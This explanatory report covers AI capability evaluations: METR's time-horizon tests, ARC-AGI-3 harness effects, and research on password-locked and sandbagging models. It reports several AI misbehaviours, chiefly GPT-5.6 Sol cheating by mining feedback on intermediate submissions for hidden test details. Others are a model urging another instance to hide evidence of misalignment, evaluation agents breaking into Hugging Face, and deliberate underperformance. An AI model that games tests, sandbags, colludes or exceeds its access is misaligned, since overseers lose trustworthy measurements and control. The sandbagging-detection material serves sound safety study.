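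METR therefore judged Sol mainly on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This evidence led it to believe that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models in software and research. METR concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. These conclusions may well be right, but the time-horizon test contributed little to them.

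### How a setup can encourage cheating

The cheating rate depends on the setup as well as the model. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions can both influence it. The wording also affects what counts as cheating, because a strategy breaks the rules only if the instructions prohibit it.

This makes it harder to elicit a model's best performance. Evaluators often tell agents to keep working and aim for the highest score, because many agents quit too early. The same instructions may push an agent to cheat once it runs out of legitimate ideas. Feedback from intermediate submissions helps an agent correct its mistakes, but Sol cheated by using these submissions to extract information about the tests. METR's report on Sol doesn't compare cheating rates under different prompts, so it is unclear how much of Sol's cheating a better prompt would have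 prevented. The report did use the same scaffold, ReAct, when comparing Sol with earlier models.

The best remedy is to close the loophole, state the rule plainly and run the task again, which produces honest attempts where the first test had none. Rerunning the task takes time, and the changed version may be harder, so an evaluator who wants to compare models should also rerun the earlier ones on it. Stating the rule without closing the loophole works only if the model obeys the rule.

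METR found Sol's openness about its cheating somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had not trained the model to make its written reasoning look better. It also monitored the model's use inside the company and told METR about incidents it found, including attempts by the model to get another instance to hide evidence of misalignment. METR argues that these practices would probably have caught more serious tendencies too. METR would worry more if future models showed far less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.

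If detected cheating fell sharply from one model to the next, the new model might be more honest, or it might hide its cheating better. If it were hiding cheating, evaluators would credit the cheated runs as successes. The measured time horizon would then rise, and evaluators could not tell why from the data. METR also saw Sol reason about the test environment, and a model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform, which would lower its score. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which showed that highly capable setups also need containment.

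### Too few tasks that the model fails

A time-horizon test needs tasks that the model can't do. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR sets lower and upper bounds on a model's ability by using a mix of easy tasks that it solves and harder ones that it fails. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and the upper bound started to become unreliable.

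In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) of METR reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She attributes the interval's width to the models having nearly exhausted the test. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," said David Rein, also of METR, according to Understanding AI.

The width follows from the statistics of the logistic curve. The information a run gives about the horizon is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success on that task. This is 0.25 when the chance is 50% and about 0.01 when it is 99%, so one run of a task that the model has an even chance of solving gives about as much information as 25 runs of tasks that it almost always solves. As models improve, most of the 228 tasks become ones they almost always solve, so fewer tasks provide useful evidence.

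In January 2026, METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the confidence intervals for the strongest models of the time. A little over three months later, in May, it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. This was the first model whose time horizon passed 16 hours, above which METR considers its measurements unreliable. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives Mythos Preview's time horizon as at least 16 hours and notes that only five of the 228 tasks were that long.

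Suppose a model solves all five of the longest tasks. The 95% Wilson interval for its success rate on tasks of that kind is 57% to 100%. The lower end is above 50%, so the results support a horizon longer than those tasks, but the upper end is compatible with a horizon of 20 hours, 200 hours or any other length. If the model fails one of the five, the interval is 38% to 96%, and the results no longer rule out a horizon shorter than the tasks. Five tasks are too few to tell these cases apart with confidence.

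"At least 16 hours" is the right way to report Mythos Preview's result, because it tells readers where the useful evidence ends and that the estimate lies beyond that point. Reporting exactly 16 hours would present a limit of the test as a limit of the model. A precise higher figure, such as 30 hours, would require extending the fitted curve into a range with almost no tasks, where the result depends on the curve's assumed shape.

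Readers could still take "at least 16 hours" for a guarantee. The figure is the edge of the range in which METR trusts its tasks, not the lower end of a confidence interval. Opus 4.6 had an estimate of 12 hours, with an interval that reached down to 5.3 hours, and Mythos Preview's score has the same kind of uncertainty. To give a statistical lower bound, a report should print the lower end of the interval beside the words "at least".

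METR's data don't establish whether GPT-5.6 Sol or Mythos Preview was more capable. The Decoder concluded that Mythos Preview still led, which fits Sol's 11.3-hour estimate. But Sol's interval under the same rule goes up to 40 hours, and legitimate attempts at the tasks where it cheated could have raised the estimate.

### The attempt to find a ceiling for Mythos 5

In June 2026, METR tried a shorter method on the next model in the series, Claude Mythos 5. To get a quick upper bound, it ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, some of them centred on AI research (METR, 2026). The design made sense if the model failed most of them. If a model failed all 38, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate would extend only to about 9%, which is good evidence that it can't reliably do such work in the setup used. Easy tasks would have added almost nothing to that conclusion, so METR could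 leave them out.

But Mythos 5 generally did better than an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, and it solved some tasks that every public model METR had previously tested had failed. METR reported that it could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities with these tasks, and that it would need to develop more hard tasks to set one by testing alone.

METR relied on other evidence to judge that Mythos 5 was likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. The results were consistent with steady progress along the existing trend, as was a small amount of information from Anthropic. METR said that a more confident assessment would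 need more time, tests and information from the developer.

METR appealed to the trend for both Sol and Mythos 5, and this is the weakest part of its reasoning. The trend comes from the same kind of measurement that had just stopped working, so a model far above the line would have been hard to recognise. The trend also depends on which years are included. Cotra calculated that the best model would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026 if horizons kept doubling a little less than twice a year, as they had from 2019 to 2025. She allowed for faster recent progress and put her median forecast at 24 hours. Less than two months later, after the Opus 4.6 result, she called her forecasts for software much too conservative. Under METR's figure for the period since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, much larger jumps count as "on trend".

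The failures METR saw in Mythos 5 are more direct evidence, but they come from a few difficult tasks, and better elicitation might remove some of them. For example, a model that misreads a subtle instruction could do better if the scaffold had it restate the task and check its understanding first.

### METR's update of November 2026

METR's update of 20 November added longer tasks, which its old set had lacked, and open-ended tasks relevant to automating AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of feasible tasks was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with about sevenfold if they double every 131 days. If a work week means a 50% horizon of about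 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra reached the level that Cotra had given a one-in-five chance of being exceeded by the end of the year.

Longer tasks help restore the upper side of the bracket, but their human times are harder to measure. In the January set, METR had estimated rather than measured the human times for most tasks over eight hours. The update by Kinniment and colleagues includes one appendix on estimating difficulty and another on diagnostics for the time horizons. In October, Nguyen and Fithian had advised readers to interpret horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially as test sets grow to include longer tasks.

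Because METR averages only the successful human attempts, a task that several people failed and one expert finished in three hours counts as a three-hour task. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. METR's rule therefore underestimates the horizons, which is appropriate for a lower bound. The trend itself could also be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, because those tasks would then appear too short relative to the easy ones. ErnestScribbler could not check this with the public data and asked METR for more data.

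The models did worse on tasks that depend on judgement. In one new task, they designed AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

The accounts of the first task differ slightly. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar may be lower than what METR's staff would find useful in their own work. Either way, the models had improved over the year but were still weak.

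One explanation for the gap is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to a choice such as a research direction, where success may take months to become clear. METR had seen signs of the gap before. Agents did worse on messier tasks in its original study, and METR later found that their scores dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

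Weak elicitation could also be part of the reason for the low scores on judgement tasks. AISI found that larger token budgets help most when an agent can check its own work, but an agent designing an evaluation has no such check. It might do better with examples of designs that METR's researchers had liked, or with a round of criticism from one of them. Like other scores, these are lower bounds, and evaluators have had much less practice raising them than raising coding scores.

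Human scoring removes one of the problems that spoiled Sol's result, because there are no hidden tests for the model to extract. But it is slow and expensive, and it depends on the standards of a few reviewers, who may disagree or become stricter as models improve. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. OpenAI had published similar evidence two days before the update, reporting that its models did worse on real work assigned by its employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original set. People disagree about how to interpret that difference, and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed METR's more creative tasks, thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work.

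## ARC-AGI-3: the same model on a standard and an adapted setup

ARC Prize, a non-profit that builds reasoning benchmarks, tests some models on the same games in two setups, which shows how much the setup alone can change a score. In its November results on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard setup (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

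### How the games and the scoring work

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games. At each step the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, and a set of legal actions. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the player isn't told which cells form an object, what the rules are or what counts as winning. A model replies with the name of one action, plus coordinates if the action needs a location, and then gets the new grid.

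The score depends on how few actions the player needs. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. A score of 100% means finishing every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

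### What the adaptation changed

The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface. The model can keep notes of its choosing from one move to the next. The adapted setup, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and uses compaction when the conversation gets long, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both changes concern memory. As a matter of policy, ARC Prize keeps code execution and other tools off during testing unless it declares them, so the adapter apparently added none.

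OpenAI had argued for these two changes in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. Its staff found that the official setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest messages. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

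ARC Prize then ran GPT-6 Astra, the September predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, in both setups at six levels of reasoning effort. For these runs, ARC Prize used games from its semi-private set, which it does not publish but has to send to the companies' servers during testing.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost ($ thousand) | Adapter cost ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
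| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 49.8 | 23.5 |

Runs with the adapter cost less at every level, so a larger budget doesn't explain the better score. In the games Astra solved in both setups, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times faster. Costs also tended to fall as scores rose, probably because a model that understands a game stops exploring it sooner.

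In the standard setup, Astra scored twice as high with no private reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which it can still see on later moves, while private reasoning is lost after each move. This explanation is a guess based on two scores, and ARC Prize runs each test only once.

These costs are totals for the whole set of games. All twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 that ARC Prize's testing policy allows for a semi-private run. The policy links to the Astra results as an example but doesn't explain the exception.

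### Which model is better?

In the standard setup, Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by almost 9 points. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table with one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, puts GPT-6.2 at 100% and Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The table doesn't name the setup, but 97.72% is far above Fable 5.2's standard score of 79%, so it presumably comes from the adapter. If so, the order of the two models reverses when each gets the memory features its developer designed.

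Comparing GPT-6.2's 100% with Fable's 79% would therefore give OpenAI a 21-point lead that mostly reflects unequal elicitation effort. The standard scores are only lower bounds on capability, so they can't show which model is more capable at its best.

The adapter scores can't settle it either. The gap between 100% and 97.72% is smaller than the spread of Astra's six adapter runs, which ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored between the two, at 99.09%. All three models are near the top of the scale, which stops at 100% and doesn't reflect efficiency beyond the human baseline. GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort beat that baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average.

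Comparisons over time have the same problem. The *Results* table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95%, an apparent jump of 92 points in two months. In the standard setup, the increase was about 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

In July, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the two memory features to 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The setups differed, and so did the games, since Sol's score came from the public games and Opus 5's from the semi-private ones. ARC Prize says the public games are harder, but Sol had done better on them than on the semi-private set, so there is no simple way to convert one score into the other.

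### One setup for everyone, or the best for each

ARC Prize had good reasons to start with a common setup. The Decoder reported when the benchmark launched in March that ARC Prize wanted to measure the model's general intelligence and leave out the human intelligence that goes into building a system for a particular test. If every developer could bring its own setup, the one with the most engineers would have an advantage. A small non-profit also can't afford to tune a setup for each of the dozens of models it tests, and ARC Prize tells developers not to treat its evaluations as a development tool. It still believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the standard setup.

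However, a common setup may not be neutral, because identical code on the tester's side can give two models quite different working conditions. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. Removing that reasoning does more harm to a model that depends on it than to one that already writes everything important in its visible notes. The Decoder also reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize used an older type of OpenAI connection that lacked features already available for Claude.

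OpenAI recommends that people comparing models use evaluations with its own product settings. Its argument is sound for anyone who wants to know what the deployed system can do, even though those settings suit OpenAI and the company had just received an embarrassing score. A company choosing an agent will use it with its memory features on, and so will an attacker. In a safety test, the 62.7% would have seriously underestimated the model's capability, since anyone with ordinary access could have obtained the higher score for less money.

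In response, François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, ruled out setups that are built to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings that weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are available to all customers. He conceded that this could create a parity problem between companies, but thought it acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and costs.

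ARC Prize now reports both results. For GPT-6 Astra, the six standard runs cost about $240,000 and the six adapter runs about $118,000, so the second setup raised the total by about half. The extra runs also increase the risk of a leak, because every run sends the semi-private games to an outside company. ARC Prize requires these companies not to retain the data, but it acknowledges that some may leak over time.

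Reports tend to give the higher score without the lower one. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% in its opening summary. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the adapter too much credit, because the adapter contains no solutions and preserves only the model's own reasoning. ARC Prize has promised to label the setup for each result, and its *Results* table would be the most useful place for those labels.

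Publishing both scores is still better than choosing one. The standard score allows a rough comparison, the adapter score raises the lower bound on capability, and the gap between them shows that the standard score is sensitive to memory. But the adapter also applies a common rule, which allows the developer's memory features and excludes code execution, so it isn't the best possible setup for each model. Tools could have raised scores further on games that the model had not already nearly solved with the adapter.

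### Revealing a skill or supplying it

Setups with more built-in help can raise scores much further, but they make it harder to tell how much of the score is due to the model and how much to the setup. Schema, a setup by Zeng and colleagues, has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. By the team's own measurement, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema. It had scored 13.3% on the same games in the standard setup and 38.3% with the two memory features.

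The memory features don't solve the games by themselves. With much the same features, Sol reached 38.3% and Astra almost 100%, though on different sets of games, and most of that difference must come from the models. This is good evidence that the adapter reveals the models' ability. The adapter also restores something the human players had, since people remember what they were thinking a move ago.

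The adapter does supply one skill, which is managing memory. ARC Prize's standard setup leaves the model to decide what to write down, and Astra developed a compact shorthand for its notes, with entries such as a planned sequence of changes to a puzzle's moving parts. The adapter's retained reasoning and automatic compaction do much of this work, so the standard score is the one to use when judging whether a model can manage its own memory.

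Schema goes further by telling the model how to approach the problem. ARC Prize designed the games to test exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning, and Schema prescribes a method for at least two of these. The model still has to find the rules of each game, which is a substantial task. It's fair to say from the 95.35% score that Sol can solve these games when told to work like a physicist, but the score doesn't show that Sol would have thought of doing so itself. When Sol scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues also reran it at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result, which lets chance raise the score.

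The clearest test of a setup is to keep it fixed and change the games. When ARC Prize did this with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used the same handcrafted setup to score 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder. The setup had supplied a solution to the familiar game. ARC Prize applies a weaker version of this test before it verifies an outside submission. It requires the scores on the public and semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games to be within 15 points of each other. Schema's score is for the public games only, so we would learn a lot more about it from a run on the semi-private ones.

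Testing a weaker model in the same setup also helps show how much the setup contributes. If the weaker model does nearly as well as the stronger one, most of the score probably comes from the setup. ARC Prize gave its first mid-year competition prize to Tufa Labs for a small open model that plays by writing and running Python (ARC Prize, 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition in December with 72.56%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same without code or the adapter, although on different games. The similar scores are not good evidence that the two models are equally capable in general.

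Code tools are a mixed case because they help the model calculate, but the model may have to invent everything it does with them. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, an outside team's setup that let it execute code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find paths, then added others to handle combat and predict patrols. Astra came up with the ideas itself, but the human players couldn't use code to calculate, and ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

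None of these checks would show whether a skill came from practice on similar games during training, so evaluators need a different benchmark for that. The Decoder reports that Guanghan Ning ran Opus 5 on Witness, his private set of interactive puzzles, and found a much smaller improvement over Opus 4.8 than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on data from the genre. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning, and two puzzles are too few to decide between the two explanations.

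### The earlier dispute over o3

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, where no other model had passed 2%. In April 2025, Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, tested the released o3 and got about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger internal scaffold or more computing power, or that the two results might come from different versions of the test, one with 180 problems and the other with 290. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the public version was a different model.

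AISI's later study of token budgets found that a tenfold increase raised FrontierMath scores by about 12 points on average, so computing power alone might explain much of the 15-point gap between the two tests. But the model, the problems and the setup may also have changed, and outsiders couldn't tell how much each contributed. ARC Prize's paired runs avoid this problem by changing only how the model's context is handled. FrontierMath now leaves little room for such disputes, since GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, its hardest tier, in September 2026.

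## Models with deliberately hidden abilities: testing elicitation methods against a known answer

ARC Prize knew that its standard setup understated GPT-6 Astra's ability only because the model scored higher with a second one. A comparison like this can't show how much ability both setups miss. To grade an elicitation method, researchers need a model whose true ability they already know. One way to get such a model is to hide an ability by training the model to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. Researchers then try to recover the ability without the password and compare the resulting score with the one the model gets with the password.

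If a model scores L when locked, U with the password and E after elicitation, the elicitation method has recovered (E − L)/(U − L) of the hidden ability. For example, a method that raises the score from 20% to 60% has recovered 80% of the hidden ability if the password raises the score to 70%. Researchers use password-locked models to compare elicitation methods and to prepare for sandbagging.

### Password-locked models

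Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced the method in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained each model on good answers to prompts that contained the password and on a much weaker model's answers to prompts that didn't. For example, a DeepSeek programming model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate the poor code of a model with 1 billion when the password was absent. The other tasks were mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

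On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability. Recovering it on MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer is only a letter, which teaches the model little and is easy to memorise. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked the ability in other subjects too, even when each subject had its own password.

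But when the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their true level. Greenblatt and colleagues saw this as a weakness in Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The problem gets worse as models improve, because eventually nobody may be able to write demonstrations as good as the model's best work.

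Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, only a way to check answers. In one version, the model made 640 attempts per round and was trained on the best 64. This recovered most of the programming ability but worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a weak solver that it produced few correct answers to reinforce. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, a round of 640 attempts has about a 94% chance of containing no successes.

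### The Elicitation Game

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning, prompting and activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. It tested them on password-locked models and on a tougher kind, called circuit-broken models, which have extra training that disrupts their internal activity when the password is missing. According to a summary in *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), prompting recovered the hidden ability of both kinds on multiple-choice questions, but steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken model.

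A later study found more mixed results for multiple choice. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of model again, in versions built on a plain Mistral model ("base") and on one trained to follow instructions ("instruct"). The table shows the models' accuracy in percent.

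| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |

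Both prompting methods worked on the password-locked models. On the circuit-broken base model, worked examples failed but the other method succeeded, so an evaluator who had tried only worked examples would have concluded that the model knew almost nothing. Neither method worked on the circuit-broken instruct model, whose accuracy stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

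Fine-tuning did surprisingly badly on the password-locked models, possibly because there were too few demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple choice. Results also varied a lot between repeats, with a standard deviation of 17 points for full fine-tuning of the locked base model. Niyigaba and colleagues did better by adjusting only the parts of the model whose activity changed most between honest and sandbagged answers, which raised the locked instruct model to 51.6%, about the same as prompting.

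Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, traced the failure of steering to the way researchers had done it. Ordinary steering adds a fixed amount to the model's internal activity. Le and colleagues instead compared the activity behind about 40 pairs of honest and sandbagged answers, and took the average difference as a direction v (a vector of length 1). They then set the activity h along that direction to the level t that it has in honest answers:

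h′ = h − (h · v)v + t·v

In one small Qwen model, the level was about −28 when locked and 68 when unlocked. Accuracy hardly changed until the level reached roughly 31, about 61% of the way from locked to unlocked, and then rose steeply. A method that raises the level but stops short of this threshold therefore looks as if it doesn't work.

On eleven password-locked models, the new method recovered 94–101% of the hidden multiple-choice ability, while fine-tuning recovered 90–103%. The new method recovered 99% and 94% on the two password-locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*, but only 44% on a Gemma model. On programming, it recovered at least 92% on three models specialised in code and 39% on a general one.

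These results depend on having some honest answers to copy from. Without using the password at all, Le and colleagues recovered only about 28%. The direction also has to come from models that hide their abilities in the same way. A direction taken from models prompted to answer wrongly recovered about 0% from models with a trained lock.

The scoring rule can also overstate how much ability is recovered. In *The Elicitation Game*, the method seemed to recover 89% of the circuit-broken model's ability when the researchers looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. When they let it write freely and counted only coherent answers, recovery fell to 35%. This may help explain why multiple choice was easier to unlock than programming, which requires more than a single correct letter.

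Adding noise to the weights takes little compute and needs no demonstrations, but the evidence for it is inconsistent. Mahran describes experiments by Tice and colleagues in which noise significantly raised scores in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark where a prompt had told the model to underperform. Tice and colleagues also saw gains on two models with trained locks. However, Le and colleagues recovered at most 3% with noise on their eleven models, and noise did not help in the results in the table above.

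### AISI's auditing games

All these experimenters knew that their models were hiding abilities. An evaluator with an unfamiliar model doesn't know whether it is hiding any, and a low score may reflect its real ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by AISI with FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested how well people can tell the difference. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to say which were sandbagging. Two were sandbagging and three were benign, but some of the benign models had harmless quirks meant to cause false alarms.

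In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It caught one of the two sandbagging models but missed the other, Cedar, which had learned to imitate a weaker model. It also wrongly flagged all three benign models and wrote, "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

In the second phase, the team got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. It now caught Cedar and cleared one benign model, but it no longer suspected Oak, the other sandbagging model. In each phase, the team caught one of the two sandbagging models. It wrongly flagged all three benign models in the first phase and two of them in the second. It therefore classified one and then two of the five models correctly, fewer than the average of two and a half expected from coin tosses. The team did much better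 in an easier trial game, where it missed one sandbagging model and raised no false alarms. Ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate general error rates.

Prompting was the main source of errors in the first phase. The team expected sandbagging models to gain more from a change of prompt than benign ones, but benign models often gained as much, sometimes from irrelevant text such as Bible verses. The team found one benign model, Yew, suspicious largely because it was weaker than its size suggested. Yew was a copy of the small model the team used as its trusted reference, padded to look bigger.

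Fine-tuning was much better at recovering ability than at proving that a model had hidden it. Training on a single correct demonstration of each test raised Cedar above its score with the password. After the game, the same method raised Oak's score on hacking tasks by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13, so most of the gain must have come from something other than removing the sandbagging. Benign models also improved, in one case by 10 points on a set of hard science questions. Such gains make sandbagging harder to detect, but they help an evaluator who only wants the highest legitimate score.

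Some of the gains weren't legitimate. Most models rose to nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration. The team also tuned on the test itself, keeping the version of each model from whichever stage of training gave the largest gain.

Training on demonstrations worked reliably only when they came from the test in question. Training on other tasks helped with Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but was unreliable against selective sandbagging like Oak's. Training against refusals helped with neither. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune on the same kind of task as the test for now, and treat detection as an unsolved problem.

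Correct demonstrations are hard to get for tasks that no available supervisor can do. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) studies this case in mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. The red team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible but wrong answers up to 90% of the time, and the blue team had only much weaker models as supervisors (The Decoder, *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*). Fine-tuning combined with reinforcement learning reliably recovered the hidden ability. According to a summary from the research programme MATS, this requires that the model cannot tell training from deployment.

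### How much artificial hiding resembles the real thing

A password-locked model already has the complete skill, and the right prompt releases it. In ordinary under-elicitation, there is often no complete skill to release, because the agent runs out of tokens, loses its notes between moves or lacks a tool that one demonstration can't replace. Greenblatt and colleagues say that their models can be used to test only for abilities that some prompt could bring out, not for what tools or extensive further training might add. The experiments therefore support fine-tuning as a remedy when a model won't use a skill it has, but they provide little evidence about how to choose a scaffold or a budget.

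Locked models may also differ from real sandbagging models in other ways. A trained lock can be a simple rule, while a model that underperforms without being trained to might do so in ways that depend on the situation. The researchers had also trained the hidden skill shortly before locking it, which may have made it easier to recover than a naturally hidden one. In a small experiment with toy models, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

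Later work also suggests that the kind of hiding matters. Le and colleagues found nearly unrelated internal directions for models that underperformed because of a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models that resisted elicitation by reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning on ordinary demonstrations quickly recovered their abilities. Fine-tuning has the best record across these studies, but nobody has tested it on a model known to sandbag for reasons that developed naturally.

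Hiding abilities artificially could also make detection look harder than it is. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team built the underperformance directly into the model, so the model produced no reasoning about it for a monitor to read. A model that has to think about whether to underperform might reveal this in its reasoning.

### When a failed attempt limits the risk

When testers can't make a model do something, developers want to conclude that it won't happen. According to *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, this conclusion requires the evaluator to replace the feared adversary with a substitute that is at least as capable. If the substitute fails, the adversary should fail too.

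The substitute's score is still only a lower bound on what the model can do with the best possible elicitation, but if an adversary really is weaker than the substitute, the score is an upper bound on what that adversary can get out of the model.

For human adversaries, checking that condition means comparing the red team's labour and skill with theirs. In the essay's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors has more people than the likely pool of lone terrorists, and probably more skilled ones. The same team couldn't match everybody who might work on a model with published weights.

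The bound also applies only while conditions stay the same. If someone publishes a better scaffold or fine-tuning method, the old red team no longer represents what an adversary could do. The developer then has to test again, and can act on the result only if the model is still under its control.

The adversary may instead be the model itself, if it underperforms only during tests. In that case, the developer trains a version of the model to do the dangerous task as well as it can, and uses that version as the substitute. Redwood Research argues that this training must meet three conditions.

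Training meant to elicit hidden abilities must cover the tasks on which the model underperforms. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly picks five for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that that task is not in the training set.

The training must also reward better work, which requires graders who can recognise it or demonstrations at least as good as what the model could do. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as human experts did, so an agent that imitated human demonstrations might do worse than one that used its own methods.

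Finally, the training must be able to bring out the skill. It will fall short if there are too few examples or if training can't teach the skill. Redwood Research gives the example of a future model that learns on the job for a month by updating an internal memory. The model might have acquired this ability by generalising from shorter tasks, and developers might have no workable way to train it directly over a month.

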